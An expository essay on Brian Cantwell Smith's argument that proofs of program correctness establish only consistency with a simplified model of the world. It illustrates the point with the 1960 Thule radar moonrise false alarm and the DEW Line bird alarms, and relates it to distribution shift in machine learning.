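# Correctness relative to a model of the world, and distribution shift in machine learning

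## What a proof of correctness shows, as argued in 1985

In computer science, a program is correct when it does what a precise written statement of its task requires, and programmers can sometimes prove that it does. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that such a proof establishes less than its name suggests. The program and the statement both rest on a simplified description of the world, and the proof compares them with each other without checking that description. Machine learning researchers later encountered a problem that looks similar, which they call distribution shift, where a program that learns from one body of data can fail on data that differ from it. It is less clear than it first seems how much the two problems have in common.

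Smith began with an incident from October 5, 1960, when an American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up its own signals, reflected from the rising moon. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would not have prevented the false alarm. Military planners were then discussing automatic launch systems, and he argued that proving every one of them correct would not prevent such errors either, so people would have no reason to feel safer.

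### Programs, specifications and proofs

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. A specification states precisely what the program should do, but not how. Smith's example is a milk delivery route. The specification might be to make one delivery at each store and drive the shortest possible total distance. The program is the driver's itinerary: go four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocery on the corner, and so on. Somebody can write the specification without knowing how to produce the itinerary.

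Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, so that any machine that follows the program's instructions will behave as specified. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on the technique in the decade before Smith wrote, and General Electric hoped to use it to prove that the programs in its washing machines were free of bugs.

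In 1985, proofs of correctness had been done for programs of up to several hundred lines. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield President Reagan had announced two years earlier, would need at least ten million lines. Smith mentions this gap, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if programmers could prove a program of any size correct, the system could still mistake the moon for a missile attack.

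### From the program to the world

A computer works on symbols that stand for things. For example, a program that gives drugs to hospital patients holds a number for the patient's weight, another for the dose, and a rule for how fast the body absorbs the drug. Smith calls such symbols representations, and his slogan is "no computation without representation".

Representations in turn rest on a model of the world, the simplified description of the environment that a specification, proof, simulation or test relies on. The designers of the drug program may take absorption to be proportional to body weight, to body surface area, or to some more complex function of weight, age and sex. Whichever they pick, the model leaves out the patient's other properties. Designers of traffic lights likewise assume that a vehicle contains enough metal to trigger the detectors under the road and that it crosses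 the junction within a certain time. Bicycles often contain too little metal, and Smith once saw the cross-light turn green when a tractor was halfway across.

Even a careful model has to leave things out, because a description that kept everything would be useless for making decisions. This is why Smith says that all models, and all thinking, are partial.

A system acts on the world itself, including whatever its designers ignored. The drug enters a whole patient, and the tractor stands in a real junction. Sometimes a machine can detect a mismatch between its model and the world. When an industrial robot with force sensors closes its claw on a wheel, the sensors show whether the wheel was where the robot's model placed it. Such feedback helps only if the machine has the right sensors and some way to revise its model, and only if small mistakes are tolerable.

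A program is linked to the world in two steps, from program to model and from model to world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first link, confusingly called "model theory", and program verification grew out of it. Smith wrote that nobody has a theory of the second. This is partly because formal techniques grew up around mathematics and physics, and mathematics studies abstract structures, so the question of whether a model fits the world hardly arises there. Nor does anyone agree on what a theory of fit would look like, or whether it could be formal at all. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Peter Ladkin (1996) disputes that abstraction always distorts its subject, though he accepts that a program proved correct may still fail to do what people intend.

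A "proof of correctness" therefore shows that two formal descriptions written in terms of the same model agree. Smith proposed calling this relative consistency and dropping the word "correctness". He thought the usual name was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

We need two more premises to conclude from relative consistency that a warning system reports missiles and only missiles. The specification must capture what people want, and the model must include everything in the environment that affects the outcome. The proof establishes neither premise, and Smith worked through an everyday case of each failing.

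### The factoring program and the refrigerator

Suppose somebody wants a program that splits a number into factors. The specification says that, given a number C, the program must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a routine that tries pairs of numbers until one works, and proves that the routine meets the specification. A user enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. It will return 1 and C for any C, and the proof is still valid because 1 × C = C.

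Adding the obvious conditions, A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, still allows the program to return −1 and −14. Their product is 14, but this answer is no more useful to the user. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules out negative answers, but then no program can meet the specification when C is a prime number such as 13.

The error in this example is in the specification and doesn't involve the outside world. Even in arithmetic, where a model matches its subject about as closely as one ever will, the one-line specification still failed to express what its writer meant. Specifications for real systems are long and complicated, and they contain mistakes too. When an attempted proof fails, there is no special reason to assume the error is in the program, and in practice people adjust both the program and the specification until they agree.

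In a large project, it may not even be clear whose intention the specification should capture. Smith imagines a chain in which the people want peace, the president takes that to require a strong defence, the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down through designers and contractors to a technician, who has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Proofs are easiest to produce at the technician's end. Somebody can prove that a program raises a certain line by three volts, but that doesn't show that it launches a missile only if the attack is real, which is what everybody wanted to know.

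Smith uses the example of a refrigerator to bring in the environment. He imagines a manufacturer who orders refrigerators from an outside supplier and wants a contract so precise that anything that satisfies it will do. The contract requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, power use of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a capacity of half a cubic metre. A cool plastic bag might meet these requirements. So might a machine that weighs more than a ton, or one that throws out projectiles when the door opens. So far the problem is missing requirements, as in the factoring mistake, but with a longer list.

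Then a customer puts a running toaster inside the refrigerator and complains that the temperature is out of range. Or he runs the refrigerator upside down, in outer space or spinning at 10,000 revolutions a minute, or he unplugs it. Each time the refrigerator breaks the temperature clause, but everyone would blame the customer, because the clause held only under assumptions about use that nobody had written down. Listing more properties of the refrigerator will not supply those assumptions, which are about the kitchen and what people do in it. Ordinary contracts still work because their readers fill in the missing assumptions from common sense, which programs lack.

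The moon example is the same kind of case as the toaster example. The warning program's model omitted the moon, which reflects radar and rises over the horizon. On Smith's account, the program did not fail in terms of that model, and a specification written in the same terms would have omitted the moon too. Somebody could therefore have completed the proof without thinking of the moon.

Adding the moon after the event does nothing about the next omission, even if a more careful team might have thought of it from the start. Smith shows that a proof cannot guarantee good behaviour in the world, but he does not settle how much to worry about omissions. He gives no estimate of how often they do harm, and he grants that some areas are far easier to describe than others. Warehouse inventories and even the flight paths of planes coming into an airport are fairly regular, unlike negotiations between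 people in conflict.

### Judgements that need a complete list

Henry Thompson, who worked on artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, wrote about expert systems in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article whose title matches the closing line of Smith's paper. An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from a human specialist's knowledge. Thompson argued that it can judge reliably only if its designers list in advance every circumstance that may affect the judgement. No such list is possible for a problem like recognising a missile attack, so people cannot rely on an expert system for that decision.

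Thompson's small example is a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the total used and bills for the rest. A customer who has used nothing since the last bill receives a demand for £0.00. The arithmetic is right and the program follows its specification, but the designers had not considered that customer. This mistake hardly matters, because the company apologises, somebody corrects the rule, and the system gets a little better each time. Thompson thought automatic decisions foolhardy in cases like missile launch, where the situation is too complex and dependent on context for designers to list every case, and where the first failure, a false launch, does so much damage that nobody gets to correct the rule.

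*Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Thompson, 1985) gives the thermostat as an example of an automatic decision-maker that people came to trust long ago. Its mistakes do little harm, its physics is well understood, and temperature is almost always the only thing that bears on whether the furnace should be on. Systems that could do only somewhat more harm already raise doubts of the form "But what if...", and each doubt names a dimension that the specification leaves out. A person can bring in a dimension that normally has no bearing on the question. After the 1960 alarm, for example, the Soviet leader Khrushchev's presence in New York counted as evidence against a real attack, but a radar specification would be unlikely to include his location.

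Thompson thought a computer could be worth using despite such gaps, depending on how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do. By his account, the great blackout of 1965 in the north-eastern United States was another case of computers working exactly to specification in a situation their designers had not foreseen. He still judged the automatic control of power grids probably worth the risk, because past performance was good and a failure would kill few people. He judged the risk of automatic missile launch intolerable, and he doubted that any system, human or mechanical, could be expected to make the launch decision in eight minutes.

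The *Moonrise* article is less measured and rules out reliable automatic safety control for nuclear reactors, along with automatic launch, "not now, not in five years, not ever". That is more than the argument supports. A device that shuts a reactor down when temperature or pressure passes a limit is much more like the thermostat than the missile system, because it has to monitor only a few quantities and a needless shutdown does little harm. Thompson's own two conditions would allow at least some such devices.

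### Launch-on-warning and the computer professionals

These papers were urgent because of a military proposal called launch-on-warning, in which a country fires its missiles as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos, so strategists feared that a country that waited would lose the means to retaliate. A missile from the Soviet Union needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and an American Pershing II fired from Western Europe would hit its target in 12 minutes or less. People would have little time to decide whether to launch, so they would have to leave more of the judgement to computers as flight times got shorter.

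Some of the people who built computers objected. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) trace the best-known group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, to a mailing list that researchers at the Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981. Smith was its first president. Members debated whether to oppose military computing as wrong or as unworkable, and Smith strongly favoured technical arguments about what computers cannot do. In 1984 Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman warned that "artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Smith prepared *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in Budapest, part of a congress of physicians who campaigned against nuclear war. Thompson wrote *Moonrise* with an Edinburgh group, Computing and Social Responsibility, and thanks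 Smith for discussions in his 1985 paper.

The cause explains the choice of examples. Nuclear launch is about the worst case possible, since the stakes are enormous and there is no way to practise. The logical point about proofs also holds for washing machines, but the argument doesn't justify the same alarm about them.

Alan Borning brought the argument to working computer scientists in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), an article in the main journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. A note in a shorter chapter he wrote under the same title credits the analysis to his work with the Computer Professionals. In the 1987 article, he calls specification, saying what the system should do, the hardest problem in building software for complex tasks, and he repeats Smith's proposal to speak of "relative consistency". He describes the proof as showing that specification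 and program are equivalent, which is slightly too strong. Many different programs can satisfy one specification, as many itineraries can satisfy an order to visit every store, and a proof shows only that this program is one of them.

Borning is more exact than Smith about what a proof can show about the specification itself. If the specification is in a suitable formal language, one may be able to prove that it does not contradict itself and that it is complete in a limited sense, meaning that it specifies an action for every input in a given set. But somebody has to supply that set, and no formal system can determine whether it leaves out some event in the world.

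Borning also discusses a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, who favoured a limited form of launch under attack. Garwin estimated the danger that electrical noise would imitate the coded order to fire. He found that even if a thousand stray signals arrived every minute, accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the calculation "in a narrow sense" but calls it most misleading, because it leaves out everything that might go wrong besides random signals. Garwin's scheme would have relied on one kind of sensor where the existing system used two. It would also have sent some 50 missiles towards the Soviet Union, perhaps unarmed, though the Soviets would have had no way of knowing that. Garwin's low probability therefore applies only to his model, which did not include these risks.

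### What Smith did not claim

Smith thought proofs had some value, because attempting one forces people to spell out the model on which the program and specification rest, and this exposes many simple bugs. The factoring mistake is one such bug. The finished proof would not reveal it, but someone who worked carefully through what A and B are allowed to be might well notice it. Smith objected to the name "proof of correctness" and the confidence it invites.

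He thought that people also reason from partial models, so if they do better than machines, it is not because they see the world whole. He wrote that anyone uneasy about a machine that can decide to annihilate Europe within seconds should be uneasy, for very similar reasons, about a person who has to make that decision in the same few seconds. As one remedy, he suggested looking for ways to slow the weapons down through treaty negotiations.

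The difference, for Smith, is that we ask people to be reliable rather than "correct", and we expect them to notice when their instructions no longer fit. A soldier who obeys an order to murder civilians can be court-martialed. Computers, too, mostly earn trust through a track record. Programs come into use because they have worked tolerably well for some time where people need them, with room for failures along the way, and a proof is at best extra insurance. Smith argued that simulation cannot replace this record, because a simulation also relies on a model.

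Borning points out that operating a system in the field also tests it only under the conditions that occur. Routine operation will soon reveal problems caused by events like moonrise, which happens whether or not there is a crisis. It will not reveal how a warning system behaves when both superpowers are on high alert, because that has not happened during testing.

In machine learning, a learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data about past cases, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. Training data are examples, often pairs of an input and its right answer, that an automatic procedure uses to adjust the system until its answers fit. Test data are examples that developers keep out of training to measure how well the system does on cases not used in training. A distribution is how often each kind of case, input and right answer together,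 occurs in a given setting. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training and test data and the distribution in use. If engineers trained a missile detector on radar recordings that contained no moonrise, and tested it on other recordings from the same nights, it could get every test case right and still raise the alarm when the moon came up.

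## How early-warning radars mistook the moon and birds for an attack

The Thule radar was the first part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the United States began building after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes four fixed antennas at the site, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, whose beams swept the Arctic sky at two low angles above the horizon. Computers used the echoes to estimate each object's path and where it would land. The results went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs and were supposed to give bomber crews at least 15 minutes to take off.

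Stone and Banner (2000) give the fullest engineering account of the false alarm in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, a history of work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design the system. They write that the warnings began at the lowest threat level and quickly climbed to the highest. Before NORAD could alert the president or the bombers, its staff had to confirm the warning with the radar site by telephone. An Air Force captain at Thule asked for time because he thought the radar was malfunctioning. He switched off the transmitter for the sector producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and concluded that they came from the moon.

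Switching off the transmitter could not by itself have shown that the echoes came from the moon, because echoes from missiles would have stopped too. It showed only that the signals were reflections of the radar's pulses and not a fault in the receiver. An operator can tell the moon from a missile in this test by how long the echoes continue after the transmitter goes off.

### Why the moon looked close

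A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse of radio waves, which travel at about 300,000 km per second. BMEWS had to detect missiles up to 4,800 km away, so a missile's echo would return within 9,600 ÷ 300,000 = 0.032 seconds. The moon is 384,400 km away on average, so its echo takes 768,800 ÷ 300,000 = 2.56 seconds. When the captain switched off the transmitter, echoes from missiles would have vanished almost at once, while echoes from the moon would have continued for about two and a half seconds. Stone and Banner do not say whether he noticed the delay.

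In normal operation, the radar sent many more pulses before the moon's echo came back. ArmsNet, an equipment database without named authors, lists 27 pulses a second for this type of radar, or one every 37 milliseconds. The figure may not apply to the equipment of 1960, but it is consistent with the design. At that rate, an echo from 5,552 km away arrives just as the next pulse leaves, so echoes from anything within 4,800 km return before the next pulse and the radar can time them correctly.

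Nothing in an echo identified the pulse that had produced it. If the system timed each echo from the latest pulse, it would have placed the moon much too close. In 2.56 seconds the radar sends 69 further pulses, and the moon's echo arrives about 9 milliseconds after the last of them. The apparent distance is what remains after subtracting 69 intervals of 5,552 km:

384,400 − (69 × 5,552) ≈ 1,300 km

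The remainder varies from night to night because the moon's distance changes by tens of thousands of kilometres over a month. But it is always less than 5,552 km, so it usually falls within the 4,800 km that the radar covered. A slightly different pulse rate would not have helped. The radar would have had to leave more than two and a half seconds between pulses to time the moon's echo correctly, and its sweeping beam would then have missed most of the sky.

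### Where the accounts disagree

Stone and Banner date the alarm to September 6, 1960, but they also place it in the radar's initial operating phase, which did not begin until September 30, according to NORAD's own history, or October 1, according to Ray. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives October 5. That date fits the other records and is probably right.

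Wainstein and colleagues describe a fairly calm night. The computers predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) also reports that people quickly understood the mistake, though it is mainly about later incidents, such as the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979.

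Popular versions are more dramatic. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* reproduces one from a book on atomic war, in which aircraft took off, crews fuelled missiles, and twenty minutes passed before anyone worked out the cause. The passage mistakenly names the radar as White Alice, a communications network in Alaska. In *BMEWS*, a memoir by a technician who worked at Thule, McManus (1996) says that the doors of NORAD's bunker in Cheyenne Mountain were locked for several hours. But Wainstein and colleagues show that NORAD was still using an interim centre, and that planners did not expect the bunker before 1963. McManus worked on a tracking radar that Thule did not yet have in October 1960, so he probably heard the story from others.

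Accounts also differ on who recognised the false alarm. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits Brainerd Holmes, an engineer on the project, who recognised the moon from a description given in a phone call that woke him at home. In Time's *Actuals*, an article about a television reconstruction, NORAD's commander dismissed the attack because the computers showed no launch point or impact points for more than a hundred objects. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* credits Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, who reasoned that the Soviets would not attack while their own leader was in New York. These accounts could all be true, since people in several places were examining the same warning. Only the captain and Holmes are said to have identified the moon, but the commanders had reasons to doubt an attack without knowing what the radar had detected.

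The best-known detail is that the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Borning gives this figure without saying what it measured, and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats it. Neither Stone and Banner nor Wainstein and colleagues mention it. Naka and Ward (2000), in *Distant Early Warning Line Radars*, give the same number as a requirement for an older chain of radars, which had to detect a bomber with at least 99.9 percent certainty by the time it crossed the line.

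That requirement concerns the chance of an alarm if there is an attack. The chance of an attack if there is an alarm also depends on how often attacks happen and on what else sets off the alarm. A smoke detector might respond to 999 fires out of 1,000 and still go off mostly when somebody burns dinner. Someone may have confused the two chances in retelling the Thule story, though that is only a guess. But if a computer really did calculate a 99.9 percent chance of attack, it can only have compared missiles with the other explanations in its program, which did not include the moon.

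### Two remedies

RCA, the main contractor for BMEWS, proposed a test based on the shape of an object's orbit. A missile coasting through space follows part of an ellipse around the Earth's centre. The ellipse's lowest point, its perigee, is underground because the missile is going to hit the Earth. A computer can calculate a perigee from a target's apparent position and speed, and reject the target if no missile would have such an orbit. Stone and Banner call this a low-perigee test but don't give its limits. They write that it removed most but not all of the moon alarms.

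This result also bears on whether the echoes looked like missiles, which the sources disagree about. McManus writes that their angles, speeds and frequency shifts did not match the program's criteria for a threat, but that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer, which sent thousands of warnings. Time says they looked exactly like missile echoes on the screens. McManus is probably right about the speeds, because the Earth's rotation carries Thule towards the rising moon at no more than about 110 metres per second, while a long-range missile travels at several kilometres per second. Still, if every echo had clearly failed the criteria, an extra test on orbits should have removed all of the alarms. It did not, so some of the false positions apparently gave a believable path.

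Lincoln Laboratory sent a team to Thule in December 1960, and one member suggested a simpler remedy, changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. The receiver detects only the frequency then in use. A missile's echo returns within 0.032 seconds, nearly always before the next change. The moon's echo takes 2.56 seconds, so it arrives after the radar has switched frequencies, and the receiver does not detect it.

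The radar needs at least three frequencies. Suppose it alternated between two, changing every two seconds. A pulse sent 1.5 seconds after a change would return 4.06 seconds after that change, when the radar had just switched back to the pulse's frequency, so the radar would detect the moon again.

The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on January 20, 1961. Once the radar used it and other improvements, the moon caused no more false alarms. McManus credits the device to RCA's engineers, who called it the "Moon Gater", and remembers a change every 1.5 seconds. Operators turned it on when they expected the moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors.

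The frequency change is the better remedy because it does not depend on how the moon's echoes appear in the computer's data. It would remove similarly delayed echoes from any other object, including one that no engineer had thought of. But it cannot remove echoes from unexpected objects within the radar's normal range, because those echoes return as quickly as a missile's.

### What radar engineers already knew

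Radar engineers knew that the moon returns echoes, though Borning may be right that "nobody had thought about the moon" when specifying how the system should act. On June 6, 1959, Lincoln Laboratory's radar at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts sent a recorded greeting from President Eisenhower to the Canadian prime minister by bouncing it off the moon. The same radar had served as a development model for BMEWS, and the detection radars at Thule used transmitters and receivers that followed its design.

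The designers had also considered natural causes of false alarms. Ray's summary of the Air Force's 1957 requirements says the system had to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it doesn't mention the moon. The rapid improvement of radars may partly explain the omission. ODDR&E, the Pentagon's research office, wrote in its *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961) that a moon echo had been remarkable only a few years earlier, but that these echoes were now so strong and numerous that engineers had to screen them out.

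So the knowledge needed to avoid this omission already existed. Someone who asked the Millstone engineers what else the new radar might detect could well have learned about the moon before the system went into use. The incident was therefore probably avoidable, though this does not weaken Smith's point about proofs.

### Geese, swans and the Flutter radars

The older chain of radars was the Distant Early Warning Line, or DEW Line, which began operating across Arctic Alaska and Canada in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. The evidence that a flock of geese once set off a nuclear alert there is weak, though the story is often repeated. *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) briefly mentions false alerts on the line in the 1950s from a flock of Canada geese, but gives no exact date, place or source.

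Borning takes the story of the swans over Turkey second-hand from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the American military headquarters in Europe received word of unidentified jets over Turkey. Other reports described 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Russian fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combined reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for one huge nuclear strike on the Soviets.

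The reported jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Borning does not say that a radar mistook the swans for jets, so the case is poor evidence about radar and better evidence of how people combine reports in a crisis. Four unrelated events looked like parts of a single attack because officers were already expecting one.

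The evidence that birds set off alarms at individual DEW Line stations is much stronger. Naka, who developed the line's automatic alarm equipment, and Ward describe a radar called Flutter, which filled the gaps between the main stations. Those stations stood about 100 nautical miles apart, and an aircraft flying below about 2,000 feet could pass undetected halfway between them. Each Flutter radar had its transmitter and receiver in different places, and detected an aircraft crossing between them by the changing signal the aircraft scattered.

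Canadian engineers had tried a similar system with the two antennas pointing straight at each other. Lincoln Laboratory's engineers expected that arrangement to detect too many low-flying birds, so they looked for a way to separate birds from aircraft by speed. A moving object changes the length of the path from transmitter to object to receiver, and this shifts the frequency of the signal. For an object crossing at right angles, Naka and Ward give the shift in cycles per second as

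f = (0.447 v / λ) × y × (1/R₁ + 1/R₂)

where v is the speed in miles per hour, λ is the wavelength in metres, y is the distance in miles from the line between the two antennas, and R₁ and R₂ are the distances in miles from the object to each antenna. Take an aircraft flying at 400 miles per hour and 5,000 feet, halfway between antennas 30 miles apart and five miles to the side of the line. With a wavelength of 0.75 metres, the shift is about 150 cycles per second. A bird at 40 miles per hour in the same place produces a shift of only 15. On the line itself y is zero, so neither produces any shift and speed cannot distinguish them.

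The engineers therefore turned the antennas at an angle to the line and added a filter that blocked slow changes in the signal. They based both choices on how they expected birds to affect the signal. The 60 Flutter radars on the line still produced many false alarms from birds and bush pilots, and the Air Force phased them out after a few years. Naka and Ward do not explain which assumption about birds was wrong.

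Unlike the moon or a bird, a bush pilot's plane is an aircraft, so a radar that detected one was working as intended. The alarm was false only because the people who relied on the radar wanted to know about Soviet bombers, and an aircraft's speed does not show who is flying it.

### One false alarm a day

On the line's main radars, an automatic circuit rang a bell when the received signal rose above a threshold. Every receiver produces random electrical noise, and occasionally the noise alone is strong enough to ring the bell. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the radar miss more aircraft. The engineers decided to accept one false alarm a day at each radar.

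To set the threshold, they counted how many times a day the circuit had to decide whether a target was present. The antenna turned twice a minute and covered 100 directions on each turn, with six bands of distance in each direction. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the number of decisions was

100 × 6 × 2 × 1,440 = 1,728,000

One false alarm in 1,728,000 decisions is a probability of about 6 in 10 million. With the threshold set for that rate, a bomber's echo had to be about 20 times as strong as the noise for the radar to detect it on 90 percent of turns. If misses on different turns were independent, the radar would detect 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 percent of bombers within three turns, which is the figure in the line's requirements.

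Naka and Ward state that the false-alarm calculation covers only receiver noise, not unwanted echoes from the ground, the sea, rain and the aurora. It also leaves out installation mistakes. In 1953, crews training in Illinois connected a radar to the power supply for the heating and ventilation compressors. Starting the compressors set off many false alarms, and the crews reported that the radars were not working. The probability of 6 in 10 million was still correct for receiver noise. Garwin's estimate of the danger from stray launch signals had the same limitation.

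The moon, the birds and the compressors call for different responses. The model behind Thule's warning program left out the moon, so adjusting the existing rules was not certain to fix the problem until somebody noticed the omission, which took a false alarm. The Flutter designers' model included birds but described them badly. Engineers can work on that kind of error by counting the bird alarms, changing the filter and counting again. The DEW Line's false-alarm probability was correct for receiver noise, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the probability of a false alarm from any cause, because the calculation did not cover compressors, birds or the moon.

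## Objections to the argument, and errors found in verified programs

The DEW Line's false-alarm figure was a correct calculation from a model that left out birds and compressors. Smith argued that every proof of a program's correctness is limited in the same way. His argument has five premises:

1. People who build a computer system write its specification and program in terms of a model of the world.
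2. Every model leaves things out.
3. A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification and does not check the model.
4. Nobody has a theory of how models fit the world, so no other proof can check the model either.
5. The finished system acts on the world itself, including whatever its model leaves out.

Smith concluded that a proof cannot guarantee that a system will do what people intend. Ladkin accepts this about programs in general but rejects the claims about models, because he thinks they do not apply to some systems.

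Ladkin's exceptions come from mathematics. A program that gives drugs to patients needs a simplified model of the patient. Ladkin argues that a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers needs no model, because numbers are its subject and the specification can describe them directly. Somebody could then prove that the program does exactly what its users want, provided the chip works. Smith had already allowed that mathematics is a special case, so this exception does little to weaken his argument, and it doesn't extend to programs for a radar or a drug pump.

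Ladkin also borrows an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. If people knew the world only through models, they could not compare a model with the thing it represents, or even tell a model of an aircraft from a model of a turnip. Since they can, they must have some knowledge of the world that does not come from models, and a specification could sometimes use that knowledge directly. This shows that engineers can check a model, but not that they will think to check the part that matters. Everyone who worked on the Thule radar knew about the moon, for example, but they did not think to check whether their model accounted for it.

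Smith wrote that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. Ladkin answers that leaving something out need not make a description false. "My jacket is red" is true whatever the jacket's size. That is right, and "Missiles return echoes like this" is likewise true without any mention of the moon. But a warning system also relies on the claim that only missiles return such echoes, which is false if the moon returns them too.

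### Three separate complaints

People often confuse Smith's argument with two others. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, complained that nobody reads proofs about programs because they are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED". Mathematicians, by contrast, come to trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, restate it, use it and look for mistakes. Even so, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

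"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that proofs of programs are too long and dull for people to check, and that fully automatic verification was out of the question. Proof checkers, which are programs that test every step of a proof, have since resolved much of this problem. But the paper also contains an objection that no checker removes. People begin with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal text has to be informal too. The idea may also be complicated. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 rates of pay.

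In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof about a program as an abstract object cannot guarantee what happens when a real computer runs it. He reasoned that people know what a physical machine will do only from experience, which never gives mathematical certainty.

Smith's argument doesn't depend on either complaint. Even if many mathematicians had checked a proof of the Thule program, and the computers had run it without a fault, the system could still have reported the moon as an attack.

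### The reply from applied mathematics

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) replied that Fetzer had described a limit of all applied mathematics. When people apply mathematics to the world, they usually prove theorems about a model made of abstract objects such as numbers and sets. The theorems describe the world if the model fits it closely enough. People usually can't prove that it does, but they can have good evidence, mostly because the model's predictions keep coming true. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and know how they work.

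*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) gives the same reply with examples from physics. Newton's laws are accurate enough to land people on the moon, though they fail for electrons and black holes. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, have proved all its functions correct, but they still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether its interface is the one they meant to specify.

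A comparison with physics weakens Smith's fourth premise. Physicists also have no general theory of how models fit the world, and they manage by testing predictions. So the limit Smith described is not unique to verification, and if a proof were worthless because it concerns a model, most of physics would be worthless too.

Much of Smith's point still holds. Barwise, who cites Smith and thanks him for conversations, distinguishes the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which includes its surroundings and its users. He is much less confident about whole systems, because a model of the user may have to cover what she believes about the program, what she wants and how well she handles a mouse. He calls modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. He also writes that many faults in working programs come from situations that nobody anticipated.

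Physicists have tested Newton's laws for more than three centuries, whereas nobody could test the Thule program's model of a missile attack against a real attack. Small errors in a model can also do more harm in computing. Barwise notes that conclusions from slightly false assumptions will be close to the truth if the world is "continuous enough". An engineer who misjudges the load on a bridge by one percent, for example, will usually get the stresses wrong by about as much. But De Millo and colleagues pointed out that changing a single bit can wreck a program, and Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. At Thule, measuring an echo's delay from the wrong radar pulse could make the moon look as close as a missile.

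Given the reply, Smith's point is about evidence. Even if the proof is perfect, how far anyone should trust the system depends on how well people have tested the assumptions about its surroundings.

### Jackson's scheme

In the 1990s the software engineer Michael Jackson, working with Pamela Zave, found a compact way to write down where those assumptions enter. His scheme is

W, S ⊢ R

The requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world. The specification S describes what the machine should do, referring only to things the machine can detect or control. W contains assumptions about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right is provable from what is on its left.

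A simplified version for the radar looks like this:

- R: The system raises the alarm when missiles are approaching, and at no other time.
- S: The system raises the alarm when its receiver picks up missile-like echoes, and at no other time.
- W: Approaching missiles return missile-like echoes, and nothing else does.

R follows from W and S. If missiles are approaching, then by W the receiver picks up missile-like echoes, and by S the alarm goes off. Conversely, if the alarm goes off, then by S the receiver has picked up missile-like echoes, and by W they come from missiles.

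When the moon rises and returns missile-like echoes, the second half of W is false. The proof is still valid and the program still meets S, but R fails. Smith's argument about the environment is therefore about whether W is true. Formal verification in the usual sense shows that the program meets S, and a further proof can show that S and W together imply R, but neither proof gives any reason to believe W.

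Changing the radar's frequency replaced W with a weaker assumption, which is more likely to be true. Engineers now had to assume only that nothing except a missile returned missile-like echoes from much closer than the moon.

Ladkin suggests writing some assumptions into the specification. Engineers can require that either the system does P or the hardware has failed, instead of requiring P alone. If the system then fails to do P, they know to call a hardware engineer. This is sensible for hardware faults, which everybody expects, but engineers can add an exception such as "unless the moon is rising" only if they have already thought of that possibility.

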